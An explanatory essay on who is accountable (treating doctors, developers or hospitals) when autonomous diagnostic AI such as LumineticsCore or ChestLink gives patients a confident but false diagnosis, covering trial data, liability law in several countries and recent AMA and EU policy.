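# Who is accountable when an AI system gives patients a confident but false diagnosis

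## What happens when an AI system tells a patient the diagnosis itself

AI systems for medical diagnosis analyse an image, a test result or a list of symptoms and return a finding. Usually the finding goes to a clinician, who decides what it means and what to tell the patient. A smaller number can make a diagnosis without a clinician, and a few pass the result straight to the patient. Autonomous disclosure is when a patient receives a diagnosis or test result from an AI system before any clinician has reviewed it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor responsible for the patient may never have seen it, and there is no agreement on who should be accountable for the error.

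In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman with a cough has a chest X-ray at a clinic. The clinic's software labels the image "normal" with a confidence score of 99.4%. The clinic lets the software act on its own above 99%, so that evening she gets a message saying that her X-ray is normal and she needs no follow-up. In fact, the image shows a small tumour partly hidden behind the collarbone. She cancels her doctor's appointment. Seven weeks later, still coughing and several kilos lighter, she goes to the doctor, who sees the X-ray and the message in her record for the first time.

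The case is invented, but its parts exist. Hospitals use software that scores chest X-rays and compares the scores with a cut-off, and one product on the European market signs off normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In Ghana, chatbots give health recommendations directly to patients. None of the products described below combines all these functions as the clinic does.

### From the image to the message

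The chain starts with the input, which in this case is only one image, with no mention of the woman's cough. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, which the Lithuanian company wrote around 2022 to explain its X-ray software ChestLink, concedes that a radiologist knows something of the patient's history, while the software has only the X-ray.

The software computes a confidence score from the image, which is its estimate of how likely its diagnosis is to be right. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scoring system in routine hospital use, the Turkish product hChestXR. It scores each of eight findings, including fractures and fluid around the lung, from 1 to 100, and counts any score above 50 as positive. The manufacturer chose that threshold, and the hospital did not change it.

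That cut-off determines which findings the software marks on the image. The threshold matters much more in the hypothetical clinic, because any score above it lets the system act without a clinician. Whether a score of 99.4% deserves that much trust depends on calibration, which is how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If the system is well calibrated, 99% of the diagnoses it gives with 99% confidence are right.

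The choice of threshold affects workload as well as safety. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which uses ChestLink, has been modelling the effect of accepting a slightly lower sensitivity, which is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches. According to a case study by Oxipit, the software could then class substantially more X-rays as normal. Radiologists would have fewer images to read, but the software would miss more of the abnormal ones.

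When a case scores below the threshold, the system escalates it, passing it to a clinician instead of acting on it. Oxipit says that ChestLink sends an X-ray to the hospital's radiologist at the slightest suspicion of an abnormality, and that the radiologist finds most of these patients healthy. Doctors therefore spend their time on cases with low scores, and no doctor reviews the cases with confident errors, which are false diagnoses that scored above the threshold.

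Above the threshold, another setting, the communication level, determines which messages the system may send to patients without a clinician's approval. A clinic could let the system send "your X-ray is normal" but require approval for any message that mentions cancer. Utah is running a similar test with prescriptions, in a pilot that examines how much an AI system may do.

### Assistive and autonomous systems

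An assistive system gives its output to a clinician, who decides what to do and what to tell the patient. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) use chest X-rays to explain how this differs from an autonomous system. An assistive tool shows a radiologist the probability that an image is abnormal, while an autonomous system picks out the normal images and generates their reports without the radiologist ever handling them.

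*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) sets a stricter test, with three conditions for an autonomous diagnostic agent. The system analyses a patient's clinical data without real-time input from a clinician, it produces an output for someone to act on, such as a diagnosis or a referral, and no human is required to review that output before someone acts on it. A hospital may expect its doctors to glance at every result but have no rule requiring it, and on a busy night nobody may look. Brown and Yamoah count such a system as autonomous too.

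Their definition does not specify who receives the result. A system can make a diagnosis alone and then give it to a nurse, a family doctor or the patient. Who receives it is the key detail for the two best-known autonomous products, one for eyes and one for lungs.

### Eye screening: LumineticsCore

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States have eye examinations as often as recommended. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets primary care clinics screen for the disease. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine.

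A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes. An algorithm checks the images for focus, exposure and field of view, and prompts a retake if they are too poor. If the images never reach the required quality, the system gives no diagnosis. Otherwise, a second algorithm looks for the small haemorrhages and other lesions typical of the disease and combines its findings into a single result. Managed Healthcare Executive reported at the time of the authorisation that a positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional, and a negative one with an instruction to screen again in 12 months.

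The authorisation rested partly on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), whose research team had ties to the manufacturer. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre that had better images. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The system detected it in 173 of them and gave the other 25 a false negative result. It also gave a false positive result to 65 of the 621 people without more than mild retinopathy. After statistical adjustment, the estimated sensitivity was 87.2% and the estimated specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly clears, was 90.7%.

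A false positive leads to a worrying trip to an eye specialist, who finds little or nothing. After a false negative, the patient goes home for a year with no specialist's appointment that could reveal the mistake. The system did catch all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand caught only 33% to 73% of cases. All the system's results are for the version that its makers froze before the trial.

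LumineticsCore is still on the market in 2026. On its product page, *LumineticsCore*, Digital Diagnostics promises a diagnosis within 30 seconds and no need for a specialist to check it. A March 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, repeats the company's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) examines a service at Johns Hopkins that refers patients to the eye clinic after a positive or non-diagnostic AI result.

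No doctor reads the image, but the patient does not get the result directly from the machine. The FDA classed the product as a prescription device for health care providers to use, and the result goes to the clinic's staff and, where the systems are linked, into the health record. In *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), all employees of the maker, followed four US health centres for a year and found that each clinic decided who told the patient. In some the doctor did, and in others the operator did, typically a medical assistant or a nurse. In the 2018 trial the operators had four hours of training. When an operator gives the result, the patient can hear a diagnosis that no doctor has looked at, and the person giving it has no means of questioning it. This is very close to the AI system telling the patient itself.

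The March 2026 review adds the qualification that the system screens people for referral and does not make a final diagnosis. That is a fair description of a positive result, which a specialist will check. It is less convincing for a negative result, which is the only diagnosis the patient has for the next 12 months.

### Normal chest X-rays: ChestLink

ChestLink writes the final report only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. It starts with normal X-rays because they are so common. Oxipit estimates that up to 80% of a day's chest X-rays in primary care may show nothing wrong, and a radiologist would otherwise have to report each one.

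ChestLink received its European CE mark in March 2022, as AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported. It is in Class IIb, one of the higher risk classes for medical devices. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, announced in March that it would buy Oxipit, and it has owned ChestLink since April (Sectra, 2026). The current product page, Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes the full version, which reports and signs off normal studies without a radiologist's read and sends all others to the radiologist's worklist with the suspicious findings marked. In November, Sectra (2026) described FDA clearance in the United States as still in planning, for selected applications.

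A European certificate lets a company sell a product but does not oblige hospitals to switch on every function, and Leiden has not done so. In tests on about 20,000 X-rays there, ChestLink could report 15–20% as normal with a sensitivity of 99.9%, according to the Oxipit case study. A Danish test was less favourable. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of the 130 X-rays the software cleared were abnormal. According to the case study, Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act also require a physician to validate a diagnosis before it goes to a patient or to the doctor who ordered the test, so Leiden keeps a doctor in the process. This is one hospital's reading of the law, and it seems at odds with a product page that offers automatic sign-off as an ordinary feature. Either other hospitals read the law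 differently or few of them use the feature fully.

Even in the full version, ChestLink's report is meant for clinicians. At Leiden, normal results would go to the doctor who requested the X-ray, sometimes before the patient has left the building. Sending them to patients automatically is an idea for a later version, with safeguards and clinician oversight. But according to the same case study, patients who can view their own data are expected to see the AI results there. An automatic report could then reach a patient before any doctor has read it, even if nobody has set up automatic messages to patients. A polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups. The attraction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, is that healthy patients can go home soon after the examination, which means that a person or a system has to tell them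 they are healthy.

### Where the patient hears it first

Places with few doctors have gone further. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software designed for settings where no trained person is available to read the X-rays. A patient there may be sent for more tests, or sent home, based on the software's classification alone. In Ghana, mobile phone operators and digital health platforms offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and reply with a risk level, a recommendation or a referral. No clinician takes part, and some users rely mainly on the reply to decide whether to see a doctor. This is fully autonomous disclosure, although a chatbot's guess from symptoms is much less exact than a reading of an X-ray.

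### Accountability and liability

When the woman in the invented case returns after seven weeks, she needs treatment without further delay and an explanation of why she was told her X-ray was normal when she had a tumour. Somebody should also look for other patients who may have received the same false message. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, put it right and accept the consequences. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate someone who was harmed. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor breached the duty of care, which courts usually measure against medical custom or what a reasonable doctor would have done. A developer, the company that builds the system and puts it on the market, can be liable for its own negligence, for example if it tested the software on the same data it had used for training.

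The party liable for a false diagnosis may not be the one that deals with the patient afterwards. Digital Diagnostics takes on liability for misdiagnosis by LumineticsCore, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A patient whose retinopathy was missed may therefore know whom to claim against. But the contract does not require anyone from the company to be in the consulting room to explain the error, and the clinic has to arrange the overdue appointment.

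The law is fairly settled for AI systems that only assist clinicians. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts hold the clinician who makes the final decision responsible. When the system tells the patient the diagnosis itself, the clinician no longer makes that decision, and opinion divides three ways. One view still holds the treating doctor accountable, because the duty of care to a patient continues even when a machine reads the X-ray. Another holds the developer and the deployer (the hospital, clinic or health service that uses the system) accountable, because they chose the software, the threshold and the messages, and they gain from saving doctors' time. The third view is that a doctor should review every diagnosis before it reaches a patient, in which case the woman's message would have waited on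 Monday evening until a doctor had looked at the X-ray.

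## The case for holding the treating doctor accountable

People who want the treating doctor to answer for a false message argue that the patient needs one person whose job is to look after her. When the woman with the missed tumour comes back after seven weeks, a list of companies and contracts won't help her. Her doctor was already responsible for her care before the software scored her X-ray, and remained so after the message went out.

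Two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, defended a version of this view in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that the doctor's remaining role is to take on the risk of acting under uncertainty and to answer for the decision. They think this leads to better decisions for patients, because a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

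But Parsons and Rodman argue that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. The woman's doctor had a stake but did not reason about the decision, because the message went out without their involvement. Applying the argument to autonomous disclosure therefore requires an earlier decision that the doctor did think about, and the usual candidate is the decision to use the system.

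The case for holding the treating doctor accountable is stronger for a doctor who owns a practice, buys the software and switches on the messages than for one on a hospital's payroll. *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports on a survey published in March by the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' association. In it, 85% of physicians wanted a say or a direct part in decisions about adopting AI, and nearly half strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Some doctors will have to answer for a service they would have opposed adopting.

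### Answering for delegated work

Doctors already answer for much of the work they delegate. A nurse practitioner is a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose and treat patients, and a physician assistant does similar work, usually under a doctor. In *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) suggested treating autonomous AI as another such "physician extender", in addition to regulating it as a device. They thought this could improve how products are monitored in everyday use and give more patients access to them.

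Some US states let nurse practitioners practise independently, others require an agreement with a doctor for part of their work, and the strictest require a doctor to supervise them. If the invented clinic copied the strictest model, a named doctor would decide which X-rays the software may clear and which messages it may send, read a sample of the cleared images, and have the power to stop the service. That doctor would then answer for the woman's message much as they would if a nurse had phoned her to say the X-ray was clear.

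This is a good reply to the objection that the doctor never saw the message, since a supervising doctor does not see most of the nurse's patients either. The independent model is harder to copy, because software has no licence to lose and a patient cannot sue it. Shachar has since written an article with Eric Bressman and others on licensing clinical AI itself, listed as related work in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*

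The comparison with a nurse is weak because software is harder to supervise. A nurse who feels unsure can call the doctor, even if her concern is something no form records, such as how ill the patient looks. The clinic's software escalates cases based only on its score, which was 99.4% for the woman's X-ray. Doctors also have a fair idea of what mistakes nurses make, because they have worked beside them for years, but they are much worse at judging software. Clinicians often fail to spot a flawed or biased model even with tools meant to expose the problem, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose work the article discusses, attributes this to gaps in knowledge, rushed working conditions and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over evidence against it. Price expects medical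 schools to close some of the knowledge gap but does not expect automation bias to go away.

Errors also spread differently, because two nurses will tend to make different mistakes, whereas the same software will tend to miss the same kind of tumour behind the same bone in every clinic that uses it. A supervisor who is unhappy with a nurse can retrain her or stop working with her, but few doctors have that power over a product. At the hospital that uses hChestXR, for example, the manufacturer chose the threshold and the hospital did not change it. Supervision is a fair model where the doctor has a supervisor's powers. A clinic can give a doctor some of those powers, but it does not do so simply by buying the software.

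### What the rules say now

Japan has the plainest rule. A 2018 health ministry notice on how the Medical Practitioners' Act applies to AI defines AI as a tool that assists physicians and gives the physician final responsibility for the diagnosis. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, apply the rule to a physician who suspects an abnormality but withdraws the finding after seeing that the AI has found none. If the patient is harmed, the physician cannot use the software as a defence, although the hospital may also be liable as the employer.

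Ueda and colleagues think the ministry chose this rule because clinical AI was new in 2018 and the rule left the existing law on doctors' duties intact. They doubt that calling AI a "tool" will be adequate as systems become more autonomous. The rule is hard to apply to the woman's case because it makes the doctor responsible for the final diagnosis, and no doctor made one. Read strictly, it may mean that a Japanese clinic could not send her the message at all, which is close to how the Leiden hospital reads Dutch law.

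In most US states, the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, who spoke at a Newsweek summit in New York (Tanner, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, 2026). "Provider" can mean the doctor or the hospital, and when Anderson turned to AI agents that act more independently, the answer was that the health system is responsible for now. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a similar pattern in state policy, in which states will let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

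State medical boards, which license doctors, can discipline them whether or not a patient wins damages in court. The boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a report on AI in April 2024 that JD Supra describes as nonbinding guidance. Law360 reads the report as holding the doctor responsible even when the hospital or another employer supplied the AI. The FSMB's position therefore rests on the doctor's professional responsibility for clinical decisions, not on the doctor having chosen the system. That again raises the problem of a message sent without a doctor's clinical decision.

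The FSMB is now revisiting the subject. In May it set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)). On November 12, the FSMB and the AMA published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability and responsibility for AI in medical practice. Their press release, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026), presents the proceedings as lessons and priorities for modernising oversight, dealing with liability and preparing the workforce. The proceedings contribute to the boards' thinking, but the 2024 guidance remains their stated position on who is accountable.

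Officials elsewhere make the same distinction. Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, who heads the Dubai Health Authority, holds the physician responsible when AI assists and a human makes the final decision. He says the developer shares responsibility if the product is defective, as does a hospital that failed to vet it. He considers AI acting as the care provider a separate case, which he says medicine has not reached yet (Gulf News' *Dubai’s health chief*). But a patient in Ghana who takes a chatbot's advice on whether to see a doctor is already using AI as the care provider.

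### What the woman would have to prove

If she sued her doctor, she would claim negligence. *The Autonomous AI Physician* (Duffourc and Giovanniello, 2024) points out that malpractice law was not designed for nonhuman doctors. Her lawyer would therefore have to fit the facts to rules about human conduct. She would need to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard the law expects, and that this harmed her.

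The patient should have little trouble showing that her own doctor owed her a duty of reasonable care, because doctors owe that duty to every patient they take on. If her doctor ordered the X-ray, the duty includes responding sensibly to the result. It is less clear that a radiologist at the clinic who never opened the image owed her a duty.

The standard of care for doctors here is still uncertain. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, notes that no body of case law applies English negligence law to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers do not know what courts will expect of them. Courts do take professional guidance into account, so guidance from bodies like the FSMB has influence even though it is nonbinding. Ueda and colleagues expect the standard to require doctors to maintain their own diagnostic skill and to oversee the AI's outputs competently, particularly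 when an output conflicts with their own judgment. The oversight requirement assumes that the output reaches the doctor. With autonomous disclosure, reasonable care has to consist of what the doctor does before or after the message, such as keeping patients with worrying symptoms out of the automatic service, telling patients when to come back, or checking new results within a few days.

Her best argument for a breach is probably that the doctor failed to advise her properly, since she could not say that the doctor misread her X-ray. A normal chest X-ray does not rule out lung cancer, and the software had no information about her cough. A doctor who did know about it should have told her to keep the appointment whatever the X-ray showed. If the doctor gave that advice and the clinic switched on the messages without asking, it is hard to find any breach by the doctor.

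Her claim could still fail on causation. If she argues that the doctor should have had a radiologist check the image, the difficulty is that the tumour was partly hidden behind the collarbone. If a competent radiologist would have missed it, the check would have made no difference. The argument about advice avoids that problem, because at the appointment the doctor would have found her still coughing and could have ordered a CT scan. She would then have to show that the delay harmed her. In an English court that means showing that the seven weeks probably made her outcome worse, and with a slow-growing tumour they may not have.

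She could lose at any of these steps even though everyone agrees the message was false. The doctor would still owe her an explanation and prompt treatment. For autonomous disclosure, the case for holding the doctor accountable is much stronger than the case for making the doctor pay damages.

### What doctors think they answer for

Many doctors assume they would have to pay as well. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians in two rounds, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians. Each physician imagined being the attending doctor at a large hospital and choosing a drug dose with help from an AI tool. They talked through how they would use a mock-up of the tool, an electronic health record screen with a recommendation, explanations and non-working buttons.

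The physicians accepted responsibility almost without prompting. One said that if the tool missed something important, the doctor, not the tool or its developers, would be responsible for killing a patient. Another worried about giving the tool any feedback beyond the text of the medical notes, because "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's". The paper's title quotes a physician explaining why, as the prescriber, they would talk to the patient's endocrinologist and document the conversation before acting on the tool's advice.

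This is better evidence of what doctors believe than of the law, and it comes from a small group whom the researchers found through their own networks and referrals. It also concerns an assistive system, and the physicians' way of working depended on that. All but one said they would form their own view first, check it against guidelines and only then look at the AI's recommendation. They accepted full responsibility for a decision they would have made themselves, and none of them had to consider a message that had already reached the patient.

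The physician whose words gave the study its title did not want to be liable for failing to catch the system's errors ("That's not my job") and would email the medical director rather than use the built-in feedback feature. Others feared that ticking a box or writing a comment might count against them in court. Doctors who see the patient later are among the few people who could discover an autonomous system's confident error, and making them liable for it gives them a reason not to report it.

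### The liability sink

The main criticism of the view is that the doctor ends up paying for other people's errors. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this happens with assistive systems. The clinician's part shrinks to a "sense check" on what the AI recommends, but the legal accountability stays where it was. The clinician therefore absorbs liability for a recommendation without enough understanding of how the system reached it or enough practical control over it. (Whether anyone can be morally responsible without that knowledge and control is a separate question from who pays.)

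In June the Medical Protection Society, which supports and indemnifies more than 300,000 health professionals, took up the argument in a report to the UK government, *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). The society says doctors may face a negligence claim whether they reject good advice from an AI system or follow bad advice. It has an interest here, since it helps its members fight such claims. Its two examples are hypothetical but plausible.

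In one example, a 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system that helps to set the dose recommends increasing it, and her GP does so. A week later she is in hospital with a bleed in the gut that needs surgery and intensive care. She brings a claim against the GP.

The other resembles the case of the woman with the cough. A 64-year-old man with a three-month dry cough has a chest X-ray, and the AI finds nothing. Reassured by that, a consultant radiologist looks at the image and reports only a prominent shadow at the root of the right lung, probably from a harmless change in the aorta. The GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later the patient has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within a few months. The first X-ray did show an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

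Medical Protection warns that the doctors in both cases could be held wholly liable under current UK law. It wants product liability law changed so that developers share liability with doctors. It says that the GP still keeps clinical responsibility for the prescription, and that the radiologist and the developer should both have been liable to the man with the cough.

In both examples, a doctor saw the AI's output and could have overruled it. If the second example had no radiologist, the criticism would be stronger, because the remaining doctor would have had no chance to catch the error before the patient heard the result. The bind would also disappear. On November 9 the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Those protections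 would do nothing for a doctor who never received the AI's advice. The other half of the policy, which would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient, would help more.

Defenders of the doctor's accountability can answer that negligence law also covers other parties. Phillips, responding to Medical Protection's report, argues that a court can look at everyone involved. Somebody in the hospital's procurement team surely had a duty to patients and doctors to test the system and keep monitoring it, and the manufacturer may have made false claims about its accuracy. Ueda and colleagues say much the same of Japan, where several parties can be liable for one injury on different grounds. Phillips also points out that an AI company may be abroad or insolvent when a patient makes a claim, and a rule that released her doctor from liability could leave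 her with nobody to claim against.

That seems right about what courts could do, but it is less comforting to a doctor who gets a claim next month, because courts are free to spread the blame but have not yet shown how they would. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, is still drafting its guidance on AI and liability, a government spokesperson told Pulse (2026). Until there are rulings or rules, patients are most likely to pursue the doctor first, because they know the doctor's name.

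The view is strongest if the doctor must answer to the patient but isn't liable for others' mistakes. Even a willing doctor needs information from others to do that. In the invented case, the doctor opens the record after seven weeks and finds a false message that they had never seen. To explain it, they would need to know what score the software gave, where the clinic had set the threshold and whether other patients had received the same message. Only the clinic and the developer can tell them.

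## The case for holding developers and hospitals accountable

The woman's doctor needs help from the clinic and the developer to explain the false message, because they, not the doctor, made the decisions behind it. The developer chose the training images and decided how the software turns an X-ray into a score. The clinic bought the software, set the threshold and approved the wording of the message. People who would hold developers and deployers accountable argue that whoever could have prevented the error should be liable for it.

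*New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, would trace that control. He looks for human choices in five places: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the monitoring after release. In the woman's case, a court would ask whether the developer penalised a missed tumour more heavily than a false alarm, and how many of the training images showed tumours behind the collarbone. The woman gave the system no instructions, but the court would also ask why the clinic trusted a score of 99%, and whether anyone compared the X-rays the software had cleared with what doctors found later. Hilbert thinks a company remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not have predicted the particular output.

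The division of responsibility between developer and deployer varies by product. The manufacturer chose the threshold for hChestXR, whereas the Leiden hospital is working out its own. If a clinic lowers a threshold against the manufacturer's advice, the clinic is mostly responsible for the extra errors.

Hospitals can also test software on a scale that a single doctor can't. The consultancy Cognizant's blog post *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared it, so hospitals' own checks were the main safeguard. A hospital could have found the problem by running the model on its old records, but a doctor who sees a few cases of sepsis a month would have struggled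 to notice it.

Making clinics pay for the harm they cause also gives them a financial reason to prevent it. Suppose that lowering the threshold to 98% would let the invented clinic clear another 1,000 X-rays a month and save $20 on each, but that two of those patients would each suffer $50,000 of harm from a late diagnosis. The clinic would save $20,000 and the patients would lose $100,000. If the clinic never pays for the harm, it has a reason to lower the threshold. If it has to compensate the patients, lowering the threshold would lose it $80,000 a month, so it will leave the threshold where it is. Making the treating doctor pay would not have this effect, because the doctor doesn't set the threshold.

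### Liability that rises with autonomy

The Canadian Association of Radiologists has proposed that liability should move from the clinician to the manufacturer as a system becomes more autonomous. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (Fenech and Buston, 2020) explains that the clinician is responsible for a misdiagnosis while the system only assists. Liability shifts to the manufacturer only if the clinician can prove that they used the tool exactly as intended. The hospital may also be liable if it deployed the tool badly.

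Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, proposes four levels of AI autonomy, each with its own rules on accountability and on what doctors must tell patients. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, also expect manufacturers' liability to grow as systems reach more judgments without human supervision. They place this in the future because they describe all current medical AI as tools that assist practitioners, but LumineticsCore had by then been making diagnoses on its own for seven years.

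Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind LumineticsCore, argues that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability for them. His company, Digital Diagnostics, does so for misdiagnosis by its product. His argument carries some weight because developers would bear the cost, though accepting liability is also good business. A family doctor who can't read a retinal image has little reason to buy a machine that reads it if the doctor must pay for the machine's mistakes. The company can also estimate the cost of this liability, because the system does one narrow task and its pivotal trial measured how often it fails.

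A sliding scale is harder to use when a product's autonomy depends on its settings. The same X-ray software is assistive in a hospital where a radiologist reads every image and autonomous in a clinic that has switched on automatic messages, though the developer may have charged both the same price. If the developer's liability rises with autonomy, it will want a say in which functions each customer turns on, which would probably be good for patients. The Canadian condition also needs some adjustment. The woman's doctor never used the tool, so it makes more sense to ask the clinic to prove that it used the tool as intended.

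### What the American Medical Association wants

In October the AMA published two documents that apply the argument from control. The first, published on October 13, covers AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that the document recommends basing each party's accountability on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The woman's doctor has little of any of these, at least until she comes back.

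The liability framework followed on October 29. Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. In such a clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

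On November 9, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants vendors to be liable for defective products. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), it wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It also wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible if they required the use of a particular product and it caused a harmful error.

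Physicians would keep some liability. The protection covers use "as intended", so a doctor who used adult chest software on a child's X-ray could presumably still face a claim. The policy is mainly about doctors who use a tool, willingly or not, and the woman's doctor didn't use one. But the clinic made its automatic messages part of the woman's care without giving her doctor a choice, which is close to requiring a tool. By the AMA's reasoning, the clinic, the vendor or both would be responsible for the error.

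The AMA's support for the argument from control doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right, because the AMA speaks for physicians, who would gain from the changes it proposes. Before it published either document, the AMA already planned to lobby for limits on physicians' liability, according to TechTarget's summary of an earlier set of AMA principles. Other groups also favour rules that would cost someone else money. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in software whose workings they can't see. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

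The AMA can't make law either, and its October 13 framework sets no requirements for physicians or developers, as KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* points out. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and KFF reports that some of them plan legislation on when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs.

### Product liability and negligence

If the woman sues the developer for negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by testing the software badly. She can also sue under product liability, where she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. The rationale, according to Wei and colleagues, is that a company that profits from distributing a product should also bear the costs of its defects. A hospital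 that only uses the software is unlikely to face product liability, so a claim against the clinic would normally be for negligence or breach of contract.

US law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one copy of a product, such as a corrupted installation. A design defect affects every copy, and in many states the claimant has to show that a safer design was feasible. An information defect is a missing or inadequate warning. The woman might argue that the developer should have designed the software to escalate any X-ray with an unclear area behind the collarbone, or that it should have warned clinics not to tell patients with symptoms that they need no follow-up. The failure to warn is probably easier to argue, because adding a warning takes very little work.

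US patients have found these claims difficult. Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024) examined 51 cases of injury involving software. The cases involved defective software for managing care or resources, physicians' use of software to make decisions, and malfunctioning software in medical devices. The policy brief warned that software is so intangible and opaque that patients might struggle even to bring a claim against a developer, let alone win one. Two years later, Hilbert was more optimistic, telling Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

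It is also unclear whether a confident error counts as a defect. If a developer promises that 99% of its high-confidence diagnoses will be right, and 99% are, the software has worked as described even for the patients who got wrong diagnoses. European law defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and Wei and colleagues think a company could argue that an algorithm that misses a lesion performs poorly but is not unsafe.

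That argument seems much weaker for autonomous disclosure. If software misses something on an image it marks for a radiologist, the radiologist still reads the image, but if it wrongly tells a patient that she needs no follow-up, she may lose the only check she was going to get. People are surely entitled to expect more of a product whose maker offers it for use without a doctor.

### The new EU rules

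The revised EU Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether a company installs it on a hospital's computers or runs it in the cloud. The only general exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Member states must have the new rules in national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. Software sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update may bring it under the new one. For some years, two patients whose tumours an AI system missed could therefore have different rights, depending on which directive covers the software.

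The old rules did little for patients. A 2018 study cited by Wei and colleagues found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, or just over one per country per year. One reason was the cost of litigation, which rises with the technology's complexity. The new directive therefore changes what claimants must prove and how.

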